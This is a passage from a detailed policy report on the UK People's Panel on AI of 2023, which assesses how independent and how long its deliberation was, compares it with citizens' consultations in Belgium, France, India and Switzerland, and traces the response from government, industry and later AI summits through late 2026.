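Connected by Data campaigns for public participation and had just helped to coordinate the open letter. Its *Data Policy Digest* (2023) described the panel as the group's "other big initiative", so the panel was part of a campaign as well as an experiment in deliberation. Three of the panel's seven recommendations asked for the kind of public role that Connected by Data wanted.

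The convenor would not have needed to pressure anyone to get this result. Tennison and Davies explain that they asked the members, as one of their tasks, to envision how people might be involved in decisions about AI. The OECD recommends phrasing the task as a neutral question, but asking how people might be involved leaves little room to answer that they should not be. The members also attended a Fringe session that made the case for lasting public engagement. Jack Stilgoe, a professor who studies science and society, mentioned the People's Panel favourably there and was one of the four experts who came to advise it the next day.

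Tennison and Davies offer a different explanation, that the members asked for participation because they had just experienced it. Both explanations are probably true, and nobody can separate their effects using a single panel. The members had heard the opposite view at least once, when somebody suggested that ordinary citizens can't understand the technology, but there are more persuasive arguments against citizens' panels. They might have found it harder to answer someone who said that voters can already choose who decides.

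Connected by Data took roughly the precautions the OECD recommends. It had an advisory group, an independent evaluator and outside facilitators, who also wrote up the detailed findings, as Davies reported. An outside facilitator can prevent an organiser from steering the conversation in the room, but is little help against bias in the task or the choice of speakers. Facilitators also have some incentive to keep the client happy.

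The advisory group was a weak check because it included people from the organisations that ran the Fringe, ran the Hopes and Fears Lab and paid for the evaluation, all of whom had reasons to want the panel to succeed. The OECD suggests a board with "representatives of different viewpoints". A DSIT official or a researcher on frontier risk would have been more likely to ask awkward questions.

The members' conclusions are more reassuring, because they include points that would have been odd choices if the convenor had dictated them. The members wanted more on weapons, which the open letter had not mentioned, and they proposed a training fund and a flight recorder, which have little to do with public participation.

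### Was four days long enough?

The OECD recommends at least four full days of in-person meetings, unless the organisers can justify a shorter time, with time between meetings for participants to learn and reflect. A British standard for citizens' assemblies, reproduced by the charity Involve in *What does the standard say?*, requires at least 30 hours over four days, and preferably 45 hours or more over six.

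The People's Panel had two full days and two partial ones in London, about a day less than the OECD's minimum. The members spent only about six hours of this, plus the final morning, in discussion with each other. They spent much of the rest listening to speakers, which also counts because learning is part of deliberation. The short time between meetings was a more serious shortfall, since once in London the members had only the nights for reflection.

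Neither the OECD nor Involve wrote its standard for a quick review of an event. The OECD advises public authorities that intend to act on the results, and Involve's first requirement is that the time be proportionate to the question. A panel could reasonably spend less time on what a conference had left out than on reforming social care, for example. But this panel was asked what to do about AI, a broader question than most assemblies have to answer.

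Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, defended her "lightning deliberation" by pointing to the momentum and trust that the intense week had created. Connected by Data also argues that public engagement has to be able to keep pace with the technology. A six-month assembly that began on the day Sunak announced the summit would have reported in December, a month after the summit ended.

This is convincing for the panel's review of the week, which had to be quick to be useful, but less so for the recommendations. A morning is too short to design a global governing body, which may be why the members left its powers open. Momentum also has a drawback, because a group that has got on well all week and has to face an audience at half past one on Friday has good reason to settle for wording that nobody objects to.

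### A larger panel in Belgium

In the first half of 2024, when Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, its foreign ministry convened 60 Belgians to discuss AI, including many of the questions the People's Panel had considered. They met for six days over three weekends, four weeks apart. The organisers paid each member €320, arranged childcare and deliberately included many people under 26. Only three members dropped out.

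Sixty people drawn purely at random would include no one from a 5% minority about 5% of the time, compared with 57% for eleven people. The margin of error on a percentage would be about 13 points, so a group of sixty is still no substitute for a poll. The members began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, questioned experts at each of the three weekends and approved nine key messages almost unanimously.

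| Subject | People's Panel | Belgian panel |
|---|---|---|
| Work | A safe transition, with training that employers pay for | AI should help people without replacing them; a robot tax might pay for training |
| Education | Awareness raising at school, at home, at work and in the community | Teaching from an early age; campaigns in places such as community centres and retirement homes |
| Human decisions | No AI judges or jurors | People involved throughout, especially in medicine and war |
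| Information | Worries about social media and misinformation | The law should treat deepfakes as high risk |
| Corporate power | Wanted to hear more about who should have it | Monopolies are unsustainable and could endanger democracy |
| Climate | Wanted to hear more | Count AI's footprint; consider an eco-label |
| International rules | A global governing body that includes citizens | Global agreements, with the EU taking the lead |
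| Extreme risks | Practical safety systems against weapons of mass destruction | Rules for AI in armed conflict; no key message on loss of control |

Some of this agreement means little, because almost any group discussing AI in 2023 or 2024 would have mentioned jobs and education, and people in Britain and Belgium had been following much the same news. It is more interesting that both groups thought of a special tax to pay for retraining, and that both raised the climate, a subject on which the People's Panel had seemed more worried than the British public.

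Even with the extra time, the Belgian members admitted that they had not reached a fully developed view on the economy, and they proposed a separate citizens' panel on it. The organisers had asked them for a broad vision instead of detailed recommendations, partly for fear that technical proposals would soon be out of date. So the size of the subject, as well as the hurry, may have helped make the People's Panel's recommendations vague.

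Petit and Oleart, who attended all three weekends, are much more critical of the Belgian panel. They accuse its organisers of "citizenwashing", using citizens to make existing policy look as if it had public support. The discussions took the development of AI for granted, and the more than 40 experts came mostly from academia, consulting and business, with no critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. The organisers also changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" what they regarded as too much criticism from the members.

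The accusation fits the members' interest in European investment and competitiveness, but not everything they wrote. They also suggested taxing profits from AI, raised the possibility of a universal basic income and objected to how the EU's new AI Act classified deepfakes, none of which a government seeking only approval would have needed.

The bias that Petit and Oleart describe is useful for judging the People's Panel. Most of the experts at the panel's own sessions in London worked on AI's effects on society, and they included critics of the industry. If people who heard from such different experts still wanted retraining, human decision-makers and some check on the largest companies, those ideas probably did not come only from the speakers.

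The Belgian questionnaire also gives some support to the organisers' claim that learning about AI made people more hopeful. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, while worry about AI's development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, although the same people warned in their report that AI might increase unemployment. These averages are better evidence than a few quotations from London. But the study had no comparison group, and the change of speakers may have affected the answers. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union warns that the figures apply only to the people who took part.

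The two panels differed most on the subjects closest to their hosts' interests. The Belgian members, convened by a government to discuss Europe's future, wrote at length about competing with other powers, which the People's Panel did not mention in its recommendations. The People's Panel wanted citizens at the heart of decision making, while none of the nine Belgian key messages was mainly about giving the public a role. The Belgian members did ask in their introduction for citizens to be more involved in important ethical choices, but in a passage on expert advice they wrote that elected officials should still make the final decisions. The People's Panel's organisers had asked about participation and the Belgian organisers had not, so this difference may be due to the task more than to any pressure from the convenor. There is good reason to think that members of the public who study AI will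 want more of a say in it, but much less reason to think they would generally want as much as the People's Panel did.

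## How did ministers, officials and companies respond to the panel?

By spring 2024 the panel's members had met a DSIT official, received warm praise from a trade association and spoken at several conferences. There is no known formal reply from the government or any company, and no known policy change resulting from the panel.

| Kind of response | Known cases, November 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|
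| Attendance or an invitation | A DSIT official joined one of the panel's sessions; Google, Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute spoke at the presentation; techUK and the Alan Turing Institute had members speak at conferences |
| Praise or a mention | techUK's deputy chief executive praised the panel; civil society groups cited it in the AI Fringe report; the environmental charity Global Action Plan mentioned it |
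| Formal reply | None known |
| Change of policy | None known |

Connected by Data's bulletins up to late February 2024 mention no formal reply, meaning a written response saying which recommendations an organisation accepted and why. A web search for the panel's name in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, also finds nothing, though it could miss a written parliamentary answer or committee evidence. The OECD says that an authority that commissions a panel should commit publicly to responding. DSIT had not commissioned this one, so the guideline did not require it to respond.

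### Officials during the week

Katie Arthur of DSIT joined the expert session on 2 November, so at least one official in the ministry knew about the panel and had talked to its members. But she was there to inform them, and they had no recommendations for her to respond to until the next day. The organisers' bulletin does not record what she said.

More senior people spoke nearby at the end of the Fringe on the Friday, the day the panel presented. They included chief scientific adviser Angela McLean, Labour's shadow technology secretary Peter Kyle, Matt Clifford, and officials from the UK and the US. Connected by Data lists these appearances but does not say that any of the speakers went to Friends House to hear the members.

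### Did anyone propose a lottery at Bletchley?

The panel's method may have come up at the summit. Connected by Data reported on 2 November that Marietje Schaake had "highlighted calls" there for randomly selected citizens to take part in AI advisory bodies and institutions.

The published summary of her roundtable on risks to society is less specific. It recommends only that governments involve a wide cross-section of citizens, which a minister could do by appointing suitable people instead of holding a lottery. In *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, a video for the media company GZERO, Schaake welcomed the time given to discrimination, disinformation and the power of companies, but did not mention choosing citizens by lot. She also noted that job losses, one of the panel's main worries, "barely got mentioned at the summit".

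She may still have raised random selection at the roundtable, since six bullet points leave out most of a discussion. But the only evidence that she did is the organisers' bulletin, and they had an obvious interest in the idea. Either way, she was not responding to the panel's recommendations, because she chaired the roundtable two days before the members agreed on them.

### What the summit's papers say about the public

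Schaake's roundtable and McLean's roundtable on science had both called for involving the public. The UK government, as chair of the summit, published the roundtables' conclusions with a note that they were not UK policy.

Neither call made it into the chair's summary of the whole summit, published the next day. In it, the UK Government used "inclusive" mainly when writing about poorer countries, women, minority groups and access to the benefits of AI. It listed governments, businesses, civil society and academia as the groups that should work together. It also set out eight more ambitious ideas for later summits, such as requiring developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, but none included a role for citizens. It mentioned the public mostly as people whose trust governments needed to build.

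The summaries of the second day's roundtables, which the UK government published on 3 November, are similar. They recommend training for "the wider public" and mention "better citizen experiences" of public services. They describe citizens learning about AI and using it, but not helping to make decisions. All the meetings had finished before the panel presented its recommendations, so the summaries show what the hosts were thinking beforehand, not how they reacted.

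Rebecca Finlay, who chaired the roundtable on national policy, wrote in Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit* that such gatherings always reminded her of "who is not in the room". She was grateful for the Fringe, which her organisation had helped to support, and hoped it would become a tradition, but she did not mention the panel.

### techUK and the companies

The warmest recorded response came from Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of the trade association techUK. At the presentation he said that of all the week's AI events "this was the most important one for me to come to". He told the members that some of their points were already part of the debate, and that the crucial one was the need to involve people. He said "we haven't heard enough from the people", while technologists, business leaders, politicians and academics got plenty of attention.

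Walker's praise was generous, and he had no obvious need to flatter the panel. But in the remarks that Davies published, he did not commit techUK or its member companies to anything. He praised the panel for having a view but did not say whether he agreed with ideas such as a training fund paid for by employers, which would cost many of those companies money.

Davies quotes none of the others who responded. Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute backed the panel, so their interest is unsurprising. Google's presence is more notable because it was developing frontier models, but the bulletin does not show whether its representative supported any of the recommendations.

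Davies had promised to tell the members about any offers to champion a recommendation. In his next bulletin, two weeks later, he mentioned feedback from the audience but did not name any organisation that had made such an offer. He reported only one outside use of the panel's work. Global Action Plan had referred to it in a write-up of an event on AI and climate change, a subject the members had wanted to hear more about. Davies asked readers to tell him about any other uses.

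techUK did follow up its praise with an invitation. Two of the members, Janet and Sharif, opened its Digital Ethics Summit in London on 6 December, in conversation with techUK's Sue Daley. The agenda published by techUK (2023) gave the session 30 minutes, straight after the welcome and ahead of a 20-minute keynote by Microsoft. The Information Commissioner spoke later that morning, and people from the financial and competition regulators took part in the afternoon. That was a better audience for the recommendations than most citizens' panels get, although an agenda can't show who had arrived by 9.15.

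Davies (2023) reports in *Digital Ethics Summit 2023* that later that day he spoke in a session called "Public engagement and democratising access to AI". The session covered what the public thought of AI, but its description used "democratising access" to mean helping businesses that had fallen behind to adopt the technology. The panel, by contrast, wanted citizens to have a say in whether and how to use it.

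The same difference appears in the report the AI Fringe organisers published in February 2024. In the industry chapter, companies and their representatives suggested that the government create "mechanisms for broader involvement and scrutiny" of AI. This is the closest industry came to the panel's second recommendation, but the chapter does not cite the panel and leaves the work to the government. It also argues that the government could rely less on "one-size-fits-all" regulation if people understood AI better, whereas the panel had wanted both better education and binding rules.

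The civil society chapter quotes the panel's demand for citizens at the heart of decision making. It suggests where citizens might take part, including DSIT's policymaking, the government's monitoring of AI risks and the new AI Safety Institute. However, the Ada Lovelace Institute edited the chapter and Connected by Data contributed to it, so it is not evidence that the panel had persuaded anyone new.

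### A question in the Lords

Shortly before the panel met in London, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond asked the government in Parliament how it planned to encourage public participation in questions about AI and what role citizens' assemblies might play, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes official records.

Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, replied in writing on 26 October, the day after the members' first Zoom meeting. His answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), listed what the government had already done:

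- an open survey for its 2021 AI strategy, with over 400 responses
- a consultation on its plans for AI regulation, which heard from over 400 individuals and organisations
- the official events and online question sessions before the summit
- focus groups, "deliberative dialogues" and an annual survey by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a unit within DSIT

Camrose did not mention citizens' assemblies, although Holmes had asked about them directly. The deliberative dialogues are the closest item on the list, since participants have time to discuss a subject before giving a view. But he described them as research into public attitudes, so officials could learn from them without having to respond to any recommendations.

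Holmes evidently wrote *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be citizen engagement*, a City AM article from the week of the summit, since the writer describes asking this question and receiving this reply. He noted that the online questions were the only part of the pre-summit programme open to the public, and called for "greater ambition and experimentation". He pointed to Taiwan, which had consulted citizens and taxi unions online in 2015 about how to regulate Uber, and to an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for an Anthropic AI system.

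He did not mention the panel, even though it was meeting in London that week. He may have finished the article before the members presented, or may not have heard of them. As a peer publicly arguing for citizens' assemblies on AI, he would have been a natural ally, but nothing suggests that he knew of the panel's work in time.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee discussed the summit at a hearing the following week, on 8 November (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). The chair, Greg Clark, asked Clifford what the summit had achieved. Clifford named the Bletchley Declaration, the international scientific report, the agreement on testing models and the promise of two more summits. He did not list any progress on involving the public.

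### The February 2024 policy paper

On 6 February 2024 the government published its response to the consultation that Camrose had mentioned. This was its first major statement on AI regulation since the panel, and so the likeliest place for a reply. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) does not mention the panel in the foreword, the executive summary or the section on how regulators should oversee uses of AI. It does cover several of the same subjects:

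| The panel wanted | What DSIT said |
|---|---|
| Citizens at the heart of UK decisions | "Regular research with the public", and a steering committee of government representatives and regulators |
| Awareness raising | £290 million since 2018 for AI skills and talent, including doctoral training; guidance on the skills that everyone from "AI citizens" to "AI professionals" needs |
| Training for changing jobs, perhaps funded by employers | £3.8 billion for further and higher education over the parliament, plus apprenticeships and short courses |
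| Binding rules | Some will eventually be necessary, but only once governments understand the risks better |
| Transparency from everyone | All government departments must publish information on how they use algorithms in decisions |

In their report's foreword, the organisers of the Fringe called it "encouraging" that issues from the event, such as bias, privacy and skills, appeared in the paper. But the overlap is poor evidence of influence, because fairness was already one of the five principles in the government's original proposals of March 2023, the skills funding went back to 2018, and the consultation had closed months before the panel existed. DSIT said that it had added the summit's achievements and themes from the events leading up to the summit, but it did not list the Fringe as a source.

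The paper and the panel differed most on who should make decisions about AI. DSIT planned to consult regulators, academics, civil society and industry on a register of AI risks, and to have officials and regulators coordinate the work. Members of the public would be involved as research subjects. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan wrote of using AI to improve "democratic deliberation and consensus", whereas the panel had proposed that citizens deliberate about AI. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose dialogues with the public Camrose had cited, became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

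Some officials acknowledged shortcomings in public engagement. In March 2024 McLean gave a keynote at AI UK, the Alan Turing Institute's annual conference, where Margaret also spoke about her week on the panel. Computer Weekly reported that McLean, asked about opportunities for citizens to engage meaningfully, said she knew of no consultation process that would achieve this, but that it would be "very interesting" if there were one. She thought the government had a chance to reset some of the ways it deals with people. James Scott, an adviser to the renamed unit, told the same conference that public engagement was often "surface-level" and came after the key decisions.

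As chief scientific adviser, McLean was better placed than almost anyone in government to know of such a process. Her answer suggests that she either did not know about the surveys and dialogues on Camrose's list or did not consider them meaningful engagement.

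## Did later AI summits and UK policy give the public a role?

The organisers had planned only one week in London, but they kept the panel going because its members wanted to carry on. Early in 2024 there was still some demand for them. In January, according to Connected by Data, Janet spoke at a regional conference on AI in education at Truro High School, and several members joined a workshop on how communities could influence the technology that schools adopt. But the organisers had promised support only until the end of March, and they were looking for a sponsor.

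### What became of the panel?

No sponsor for the People's Panel itself is known, but a research programme paid for a similar panel. Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* describes a six-member People's Advisory Panel, which the organisers ran from June 2024 to March 2025 for a year-long British programme also called Public Voices in AI. At least two of the six, Margaret and Sharif, came from the People's Panel. The organisers invited applications from people who had already taken part in public engagement on AI and chose six from different places and backgrounds, rather than using a lottery again.

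The six met online six times and mostly advised researchers, for example on which communities a set of proposed studies would miss. At one meeting, in November 2024, they spoke with DSIT officials who wanted comments on early designs for the Digital Centre of Government, a new hub for digital public services. In March 2025 the members took their conclusions to an event in Parliament. They wrote in Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025) that the programme had ended but each of them would "continue to bang the drum" for involving everyone.

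Margaret Colling has done so most visibly. She is one of the leading advocates of Let's Talk AI, an awareness campaign the University of Sheffield launched in April 2026, which tells stories about AI in short digital comics. It was her idea to put the comics on bus stops, where people who would never attend a conference might see them. The pilot covers three places, and she wants it to become national policy.

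This is the best-documented effect the panel has had. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26* quotes Susan Oman, the Sheffield lecturer who leads the campaign, as seeing a "clear line of impact" back to the People's Panel. Oman and the organisers both have an interest in that account, but it is plausible, since the People's Panel inspired the advisory panel and Margaret sat on both. The university also credits its own earlier research and six months of community workshops, so the People's Panel was one of several origins.

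The organisers' later annual reports follow individual members and do not mention the full panel meeting again. Its request to be kept on therefore extended its work by about five months.

### A citizens' review at every AI event

In February 2024 the organisers published a briefing that extended their request for deliberative reviews to all future AI summits and conferences. They also wanted decision-makers to use the results.

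The AI Fringe returned to the British Library for half a day in June 2024, after the Seoul summit. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024) names as speakers Neff, the heads of policy and research organisations, and a Liberal Democrat peer. Neff called for more places in the discussion for civil society and for frontline workers in industries that adopt AI. But there is no sign that the Fringe brought back a citizens' panel.

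By September the organisers had improved the idea. In *OpenGovHub discussion*, Davies put deliberative review first among five options for involving the world's public in AI governance. Panels in several regions would meet before a summit, then send delegates or rapporteurs to it. This would fix a basic problem with the 2023 review, whose members agreed their recommendations only after the summit had ended. It would also cost more and need a host willing to admit the delegates.

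No later summit is known to have paid for a review of either kind. Connected by Data and its partners instead organised a symposium on participatory AI alongside each of the next two big summits. Over 800 people registered for the Paris symposium in February 2025, and the Delhi one a year later involved more than 250. These events were for people who study or run public participation, and did not give members of the public a chance to judge the summits.

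### Seoul

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the UK government's list of participants, includes 18 organisations from industry, twice as many as the nine from academia and civil society. At Bletchley, industry had slightly fewer, with 40 compared with 46. The Ada Lovelace Institute attended again, but the list still includes no trade union or consumer group. The list shows that nobody attended as an organised representative of the public, but not whether the hosts consulted the public beforehand.

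### Paris

France made a much more serious attempt to give the public a role. From 16 September to 4 November 2024, people could suggest online how AI might serve the public good and vote on one another's suggestions. The consultation's report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), records 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes.

That is about a thousand times as many people as the People's Panel had, but each did far less. The average participant cast about ten votes on a list of 502 valid proposals. Nobody had to hear evidence first, and the participants selected themselves, so the consultation was neither a deliberation nor a representative poll.

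The analysts grouped similar proposals into broader ideas. They mainly counted a proposal as popular if over 63% of votes were in favour, and as controversial if fewer than 55% were in favour and more than 20% against. This produced 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ones. The popular ideas included teaching the public about AI's biases, setting common ethical rules for the whole world and preventing job losses, all of which would have been familiar to the People's Panel. Another popular idea, which covered 34 proposals, was to monitor the spread of AI and keep it under human control, partly to avoid losing control of it, a risk the panel had left off its lists.

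Participants were divided on whether to make companies retrain their staff. The People's Panel had agreed on a training fund paid for by employers, but it might have found agreement harder with a few thousand more members.

The organisers promised to submit the results to the summit's working groups, so the public had at least a formal route to the agenda. One organiser, a non-profit called The Future Society, also consulted over 200 experts from universities, unions and other organisations. Its *Citizens and Experts Unite* draws five priorities from the two exercises, including a report card on whether AI companies keep their commitments and a public ranking of models by energy efficiency. The group said that preparations for a global AI summit had never before included such extensive engagement, which seems fair given how Bletchley was prepared.

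It is much less clear what the working groups did with this. Similarities between the consultation and the summit's final statement would not show that the groups used it, because governance and skills would have been on the agenda anyway. The UK and the United States did not sign the statement, as Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2024–25* notes, so the statement's influence in Britain would have been limited in any case.

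According to the same report, the People's Panel came up in a September 2024 planning webinar for the Paris summit. That is the only known link between the panel and the summit preparations, and nobody is known to have credited the panel with prompting the consultation.

Paris also had something closer to a deliberative review. About 70 students from ENS-PSL, an elite Paris university, and other institutions formed an assembly, questioned experts from the summit and worked on a roadmap for governing AI. The students were not representative of the French public, but they could engage with people from the summit while it was under way, which the People's Panel could barely do.

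### Delhi

India also consulted the public, but with less structure. The government took comments on its participation website from 6 to 30 June 2025, eight months before the summit, and promised that they would help shape the summit's themes and outcomes. MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025) shows 645 submissions, which came from fewer than 645 people because at least one person posted more than once. The comments vary a good deal. One person proposed a smart board for every high school, with video lessons at up to one and a half times normal speed, while another mostly repeated the summit's own aims.

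According to AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on democratizing AI*, these responses helped shape the themes of the summit's working groups, along with consultations involving more than 500 organisations. This is a more direct claim of influence than anyone has made for the Paris consultation. But without an example of a theme that came from the public or changed because of it, we can't separate the effect of the 645 comments from that of the organisations.

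One of those themes was "Democratising AI Resources", which meant wider access to data, computing power and models. techUK had used the word in much the same sense at its 2023 ethics conference. Just before the summit, the organisers of the People's Panel argued in an Indian newspaper that democracy should also give citizens a voice and some control. Many countries can reasonably want access first, since people without computing power have few decisions to make about how to use it, but access doesn't give anyone a say over what the large developers build.

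### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, says that participants will come from governments, international organisations, academia, business and civil society. Road to Geneva, a series of events before the summit, will include consultations open to most of the same groups. The plans so far do not mention a citizens' panel, but the hosts have several months to add one.

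They also have money to draw on. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at around 6 million francs. Connected by Data estimates that a citizens' review would need only a small share of that.

Early consultation for the 2027 Geneva summit has been mainly among specialists. A peace foundation and an AI network held a roundtable and an online call for ideas, which drew 55 written submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. The foreign ministry's project lead for the summit helped moderate the roundtable, so the results should reach the people planning the summit. ICT4Peace and GenAI Zürich's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) acknowledges that the consultation was not a representative survey.

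Some views of ordinary people are already available to the hosts. In November 2025 a research centre in Lausanne brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days over two weekends. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and received 734 replies, 177 of them from people who were willing and able to attend. The final draw took account of age, sex and education, and also guarded against political imbalance, which the People's Panel had ignored.

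The 40 members agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, help for people changing careers and labels for work made by humans. They also objected to AI making decisions in people's place, much as the People's Panel had objected to AI judges. The proposals are addressed to Swiss politicians and society, but several would fit an international agenda.

### A global citizens' assembly?

Another of the five options from 2024 was a global assembly on AI, with a core of members chosen by lot from around the world and smaller community assemblies that anyone could organise. Connected by Data helped the Iswe Foundation, which promotes global assemblies, plan how to raise money for one. The AI assembly has not yet taken place. Iswe and its allies did organise a global assembly for 2026, but it was about food and climate change, with 105 members planned, according to Democracy Without Borders'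 *Global Civic Assembly to deliberate on food systems and climate change*.

Some advocates of citizens' assemblies doubt that AI needs a global one. Before the Paris summit, DemocracyNext, which Claudia Chwalisz founded, argued for local and regional engagement instead. A city council that asks its residents about facial recognition can act on their answer, but no world government exists to act on a global assembly's conclusions. However, a council has little influence over how a company in California trains its models, which is where frontier risk comes from.

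In 2026 Connected by Data and Iswe began promoting a Citizens' Track. Local groups would hold their own discussions about AI, and international bodies would set aside places on their agendas to hear the results. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, calls these places "docking points". The Democracy Section of the Swiss foreign ministry co-hosted the campaign's first workshop in March, which more than 50 people attended. Some of them objected to the word "citizen" because it can exclude migrants and refugees. Others complained that meetings for "stakeholders" mostly empower people with money and specialised knowledge, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026).

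The campaign's main target is the United Nations, which has set up two new bodies. One is a scientific panel, and the UN's *Panel Members* lists 40 people from academia, companies, civil society, governments and the technical community. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which, according to the UN, first met in Geneva in July 2026 for two days and 12 official sessions. Its co-chairs took written submissions beforehand, including one from the Citizens' Track, and the campaigners held a launch event at the UN's Geneva headquarters during the week of the meeting. This gave access to people who campaign for public participation, but fell some way short of giving the public a role.

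The campaigners hope that hundreds of community assemblies will feed into the next Dialogue, which is due to take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 (UN, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). But Connected by Data (2026) acknowledged in July that the Track had no dedicated budget for its next steps. Connected by Data, which convened the People's Panel, was always meant to be a five-year campaign and is due to close in March 2027 (*Data and AI public engagement*, 2026), before both the Dialogue and the Geneva summit. The Track will therefore need a new host as well as funding.

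### The UK since 2024

A 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 60% of UK adults did not feel they had meaningful input into government decisions about AI, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The other 40% may include people who had no opinion as well as people who felt they had input.

The one clear success has been a project in autumn 2025, in which more than 1,000 students in 23 schools and other settings discussed generative AI in workshops that their teachers could run from a kit. Connected by Data designed the project with government policy specialists, and the Department for Education paid part of the cost. In January 2026 the department published new safety standards for AI products in education. Fay Skevington, a department official, said that the students' views had "directly informed" the standards.

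No official has said anything comparable about the People's Panel. The difference probably has more to do with the circumstances than with the quality of the discussion. The department wanted the students' views, had a document to revise and asked about one use of AI that they knew well, whereas the People's Panel gave broad advice to a ministry that had not asked for it. However, the student project did not choose its participants by lottery, and it gave nobody a lasting role.

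DSIT's own new advisory body consists of experts. DSIT (2025) advertised for people to join a Responsible AI Advisory Panel to help shape the use of AI in the public sector. According to GDS, the government's digital service, the panel first met on 2 March 2026, with a minister present. Jeni Tennison, the founder of Connected by Data, chairs it, and the TUC has a representative. Both organisations were among those behind the 2023 open letter, and they now have a regular way to advise ministers, which is a real change since Bletchley. But the members are there for their expertise or their organisation, and the panel advises on the government's own use of AI, so frontier risk is largely outside its remit.

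*Beyond digital ID* (Horton, 2026) reports that about 120 people, chosen at random to mirror the country, spent weekends and evenings in June 2026 debating digital ID. The group was more than ten times the size of the People's Panel, and Tennison sits on the digital ID process's oversight board. This example makes it harder to argue that such a process is impractical for AI, though digital ID has the advantage of being a single policy that the government can adopt, change or drop.

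The latest proposal for a permanent body came from Scotland. In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh gathered 99 people from government, the NHS, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public for a day of discussion. The resulting report urges the UK Government to set up a properly resourced standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, with members chosen at random. No such assembly is known to exist at DSIT. The report's recommendations to the Scottish Government were different and included sustained investment in skills.

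Ministers have done more on skills than on public participation, but campaigners think they have focused too much on the economy. Over 70 signatories of an open letter asked for AI education for everyone, and a DSIT minister replied. When the government launched its AI Skills Hub in early 2026 without involving community groups, more than 100 signed a second letter, which had not been answered when Connected by Data wrote its annual report. Museums and science centres have provided some public AI education. Between January and April 2026, 70,021 people tried hands-on activities in a national programme called Demystifying AI, according to the Association for Science and Discovery Centres' *Over 70,000 people explore artificial intelligence through national ‘Demystifying AI’ programme* (2026).

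### The seven recommendations in late 2026

The organisers and their partners say the People's Panel helped inspire the advisory panel of 2024–25, Let's Talk AI and the Citizens' Track. Nobody is known to have credited it with the other developments in this table.

| The panel wanted | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A global governing body that includes citizens | The UN has a scientific panel of 40 and a forum for discussion. Neither governs AI, and neither is known to reserve places for citizens. |
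| UK governance with citizens at its heart | Experts advise the government on its own use of AI. Participants at the Edinburgh event asked for a standing citizens' assembly. |
| Awareness raising | Let's Talk AI is a pilot in three places, and Demystifying AI reached about 70,000 people. Government schemes focus on workers and schools. |
| A safe transition, with training | The government has an AI Skills Hub, and employers can spend the apprenticeship levy on apprenticeship units. No fund for people who lose their jobs to AI is known. |
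| A continued conversation, with the panel kept on | The promised support ended in March 2024. A few members remain active, and their convenor is due to close in March 2027. |
| An inclusive vision of life with AI | France, Switzerland and some British schools have held separate exercises. No shared national vision is known to have come from them. |
| Transparency, including a flight recorder | UK departments must publish how they use algorithms in decisions. EU rules on automatic logs for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, without the open sharing the panel wanted. |
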